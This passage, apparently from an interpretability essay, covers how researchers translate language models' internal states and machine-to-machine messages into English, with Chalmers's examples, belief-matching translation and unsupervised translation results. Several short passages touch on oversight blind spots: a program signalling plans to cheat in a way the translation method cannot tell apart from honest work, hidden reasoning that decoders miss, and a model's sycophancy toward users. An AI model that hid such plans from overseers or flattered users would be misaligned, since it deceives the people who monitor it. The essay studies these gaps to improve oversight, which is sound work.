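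Another of Chalmers's examples is harder to describe in an English sentence. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would do both. The edited state is narrower than this belief, and English has no ready name for it.

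A label can also name the wrong kind of thing. Anthropic found an SAE feature for sycophancy that is active when a model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the feature might be a disposition to flatter instead of a thought about flattery.

Chalmers allows that some of a system's propositions may not be expressible in any existing language, and suggests inventing notation for them. Other states may not have the form of a sentence. A mouse's internal map, for example, can be right or wrong about where things are, but a drawing would convey it better than a list of statements.

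What a state refers to may also depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different. A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth but mean a different substance by "water". If this is right, inspecting a network can't always show what its states refer to. Chalmers suggests using a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which is usually enough to explain behaviour.

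### Messages between machines

The term "neuralese" comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017). The researchers trained pairs of programs to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, each program had to drive a car across an intersection without seeing the other car. Nobody spoke both English and the programs' language, so the researchers needed another way to match messages with phrases. They proposed that a message and a phrase mean the same thing if they give a listener the same belief about the sender's situation.

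Let *x*_a be what the sender observes, *x*_b what the listener observes, and *z* the message. The listener's belief after the message is

β(*z*, *x*_b) = p(*x*_a | *z*, *x*_b),

the probability of each situation the sender might be in. Bayes' rule gives this from how likely each situation is and how often senders use *z* in it. The mismatch between the message *z* and an English phrase *z*′ is

q(*z*, *z*′) = E[D_KL(β(*z*, *x*_b) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*_b))].

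E averages over situations, with more weight on those where senders would use both *z* and *z*′. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of β log(β/β′) over the sender's possible situations, where β and β′ are the probabilities of each situation after the message and after the phrase. D_KL is zero if the two beliefs are identical. The translation of *z* is the phrase with the lowest q.

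In a version of the paper's own example, the sender sees a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, each equally likely. It has a message that it sends only for the hexagon, but the listener's language has just two phrases, "few sides" and "many sides". The hexagon has probability 1 given the sender's message. It has probability ½ given "many sides", so the mismatch is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. It has probability 0 given "few sides", so the mismatch is infinite and "many sides" is the best translation.

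If the listener had to pull a lever for the shape's size, "few sides" would work better, because the listener would wrongly imagine the triangle but always pull the correct lever, "large". Andreas and colleagues matched beliefs instead of actions because they wanted people to understand the messages as well as act on them.

They also proved that if rewards run from 0 to 1, the listener acts rationally and the mismatch is at most *D* (using natural logarithms), translating this way lowers the expected reward by at most √(2*D*). For a mismatch of 0.005, the limit is 0.1. In the shapes example, *D* is 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which is more than the maximum reward, so the guarantee is useful only for close translations.

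In the experiments, the listener received a translated message and had to choose which of two situations the sender was in. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Game | Phrase people most often used in such situations | Phrase with the best-matching belief | Human message, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Birds | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 45% | 57% | 77% |

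Matching beliefs worked better in all three games. In the colour game, the translated messages were slightly more useful than people's own, apparently because the programs had found a better strategy. However, the listener was a program that imitated people, and its choices agreed with real people's only 77 to 83% of the time.

This method always returns a phrase, even if none fits well, as in the driving game. It also defines a message's meaning by what it reveals about the sender's observations. A program could use one message when it planned to do a task honestly and another when it planned to cheat. If its observations were the same in both cases, the method would translate both messages the same way, even though an overseer would need to know the difference.

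### Translating without shared examples

The researchers had matched messages with phrases by observing programs and people playing the same games. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to do without such pairs. One program saw a photograph and sent six symbols from a set of 64, and another used them to pick the photograph out of ten. The translator learned from these messages and a separate collection of English captions for the same set of photographs, without being told which caption went with which message. It was trained partly by translating from one language to the other and back.

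Levy and colleagues scored the translations by BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences they share with human captions. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on the game, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained programs. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions. These scores are low for machine translation, but the output usually named the main object. It also invented details, such as a mouse that wasn't in the picture.

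The untrained programs are a useful null control but an easy one to beat, because their score of 0.07 suggests that their translations barely resembled captions. A fluent caption of the wrong photograph might score much higher. Comparing each translation with captions for a different photograph would show how much of the score comes from resembling a typical caption.

In one version of the game, all ten photographs showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes. The word "giraffe" would have led to the right photograph only about one time in ten, but the programs succeeded 71% of the time, so their messages must have contained more specific information. Levy and colleagues suspect the messages described features like camera angle, background or size. Yet the translations scored 7.4, higher than in two of the other three versions. A translation can apparently score fairly well by naming the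 giraffe while missing what distinguishes the messages.

### Readings with gaps

When no human word fits an internal state, researchers can still describe when it occurs and what it does. For example, they might report that a pattern becomes active when two sources disagree, and that removing it makes the model repeat whichever source came first. They can test this description on new texts and with further interventions, without claiming to know what the pattern means to the model. Scholars had a similar partial understanding of some Linear B words before anyone could sound out the script. They had worked out that two words in accounts listing women meant "boys" and "girls", though Judson notes that they didn't at first know which was which.

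If the pattern's function is also hard to state, researchers can describe the pattern by examples, including similar texts that do not activate it. The examples need to cover weak as well as strong activity. People can often learn to sort things they have no word for. To test the description, researchers could give one group the examples and another the best English label, then ask both to predict which new texts will activate the pattern. If the group with the examples does clearly better, the label leaves something out.

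A third option is to give the nearest phrase and report how much of the message it conveys. In the shapes example, the original message identifies which of three shapes the sender saw, so it carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. "Many sides" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it conveys 0.58 bits, or 37% of the message. A reader who saw "many sides (37%)" would know that most of the content was missing.

The FVE gives a similar figure for an activation, but the part that determines an answer can be a small share of the variance, as it was in the J-space experiments. Measuring how much of the model's performance a reading explains is more informative. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems normally and 20% when researchers replace an activation with an average. If it solves 50% when they restore only the part that the reading describes, the reading accounts for (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or half, of what the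 activation contributes.

Someone whose reading keeps failing could excuse the failure by saying that the model has a concept for which English has no word. But a random direction in the activations probably has no English name either. To support the claim, a researcher would have to show that the model uses the unnamed pattern and that people can learn from examples to predict when it is active. Trying longer descriptions first would also help, since "six-sided shape" describes a hexagon without using the word.

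### Whether ordinary steps will last

Most of the latent reasoning that researchers have read so far consists of ordinary steps, such as the sums in the word problems and the "spider" in the question about legs. This is to be expected, because language models learn from human text, and the concepts in that text help predict more of it. Even looping, which Astra reportedly uses, doesn't let a model carry more hidden state from token to token, so long chains of reasoning probably still depend on written words.

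The tools are biased towards this conclusion, though. The logit lens and the J-lens return only tokens, so they can find states that match words but miss much of the rest, such as whatever kept the model writing in Spanish after the swap to "French". Where Dilgren and Wiegreffe couldn't recover complete steps for a wrong answer, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or it may have used steps that the method can't recognise.

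Training could also affect whether a model develops states that no human word fits. Rewarding a model only for correct answers would probably encourage human steps less than the training of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, which had written solutions to imitate. The photograph experiment hints at this effect of training. How well a message translated in one training run didn't predict how well the message for the same photograph translated in another, and Levy and colleagues infer that each pair of programs had developed its own language. But those programs had never learned English, so they are a poor guide to how far a language model would drift from it.

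The view that latent reasoning is mostly ordinary is therefore reasonable for the models and problems researchers have studied, but it is a weak basis for predicting what models trained differently will do. Researchers could look for a change by applying the same decoder to the same problems in each new model and reporting how much of the model's performance its readings explain. If that share fell while the answers improved, the model might be using steps the decoder can't express. The decoder might also just fit the new model poorly, so researchers would first need to check it on planted facts.
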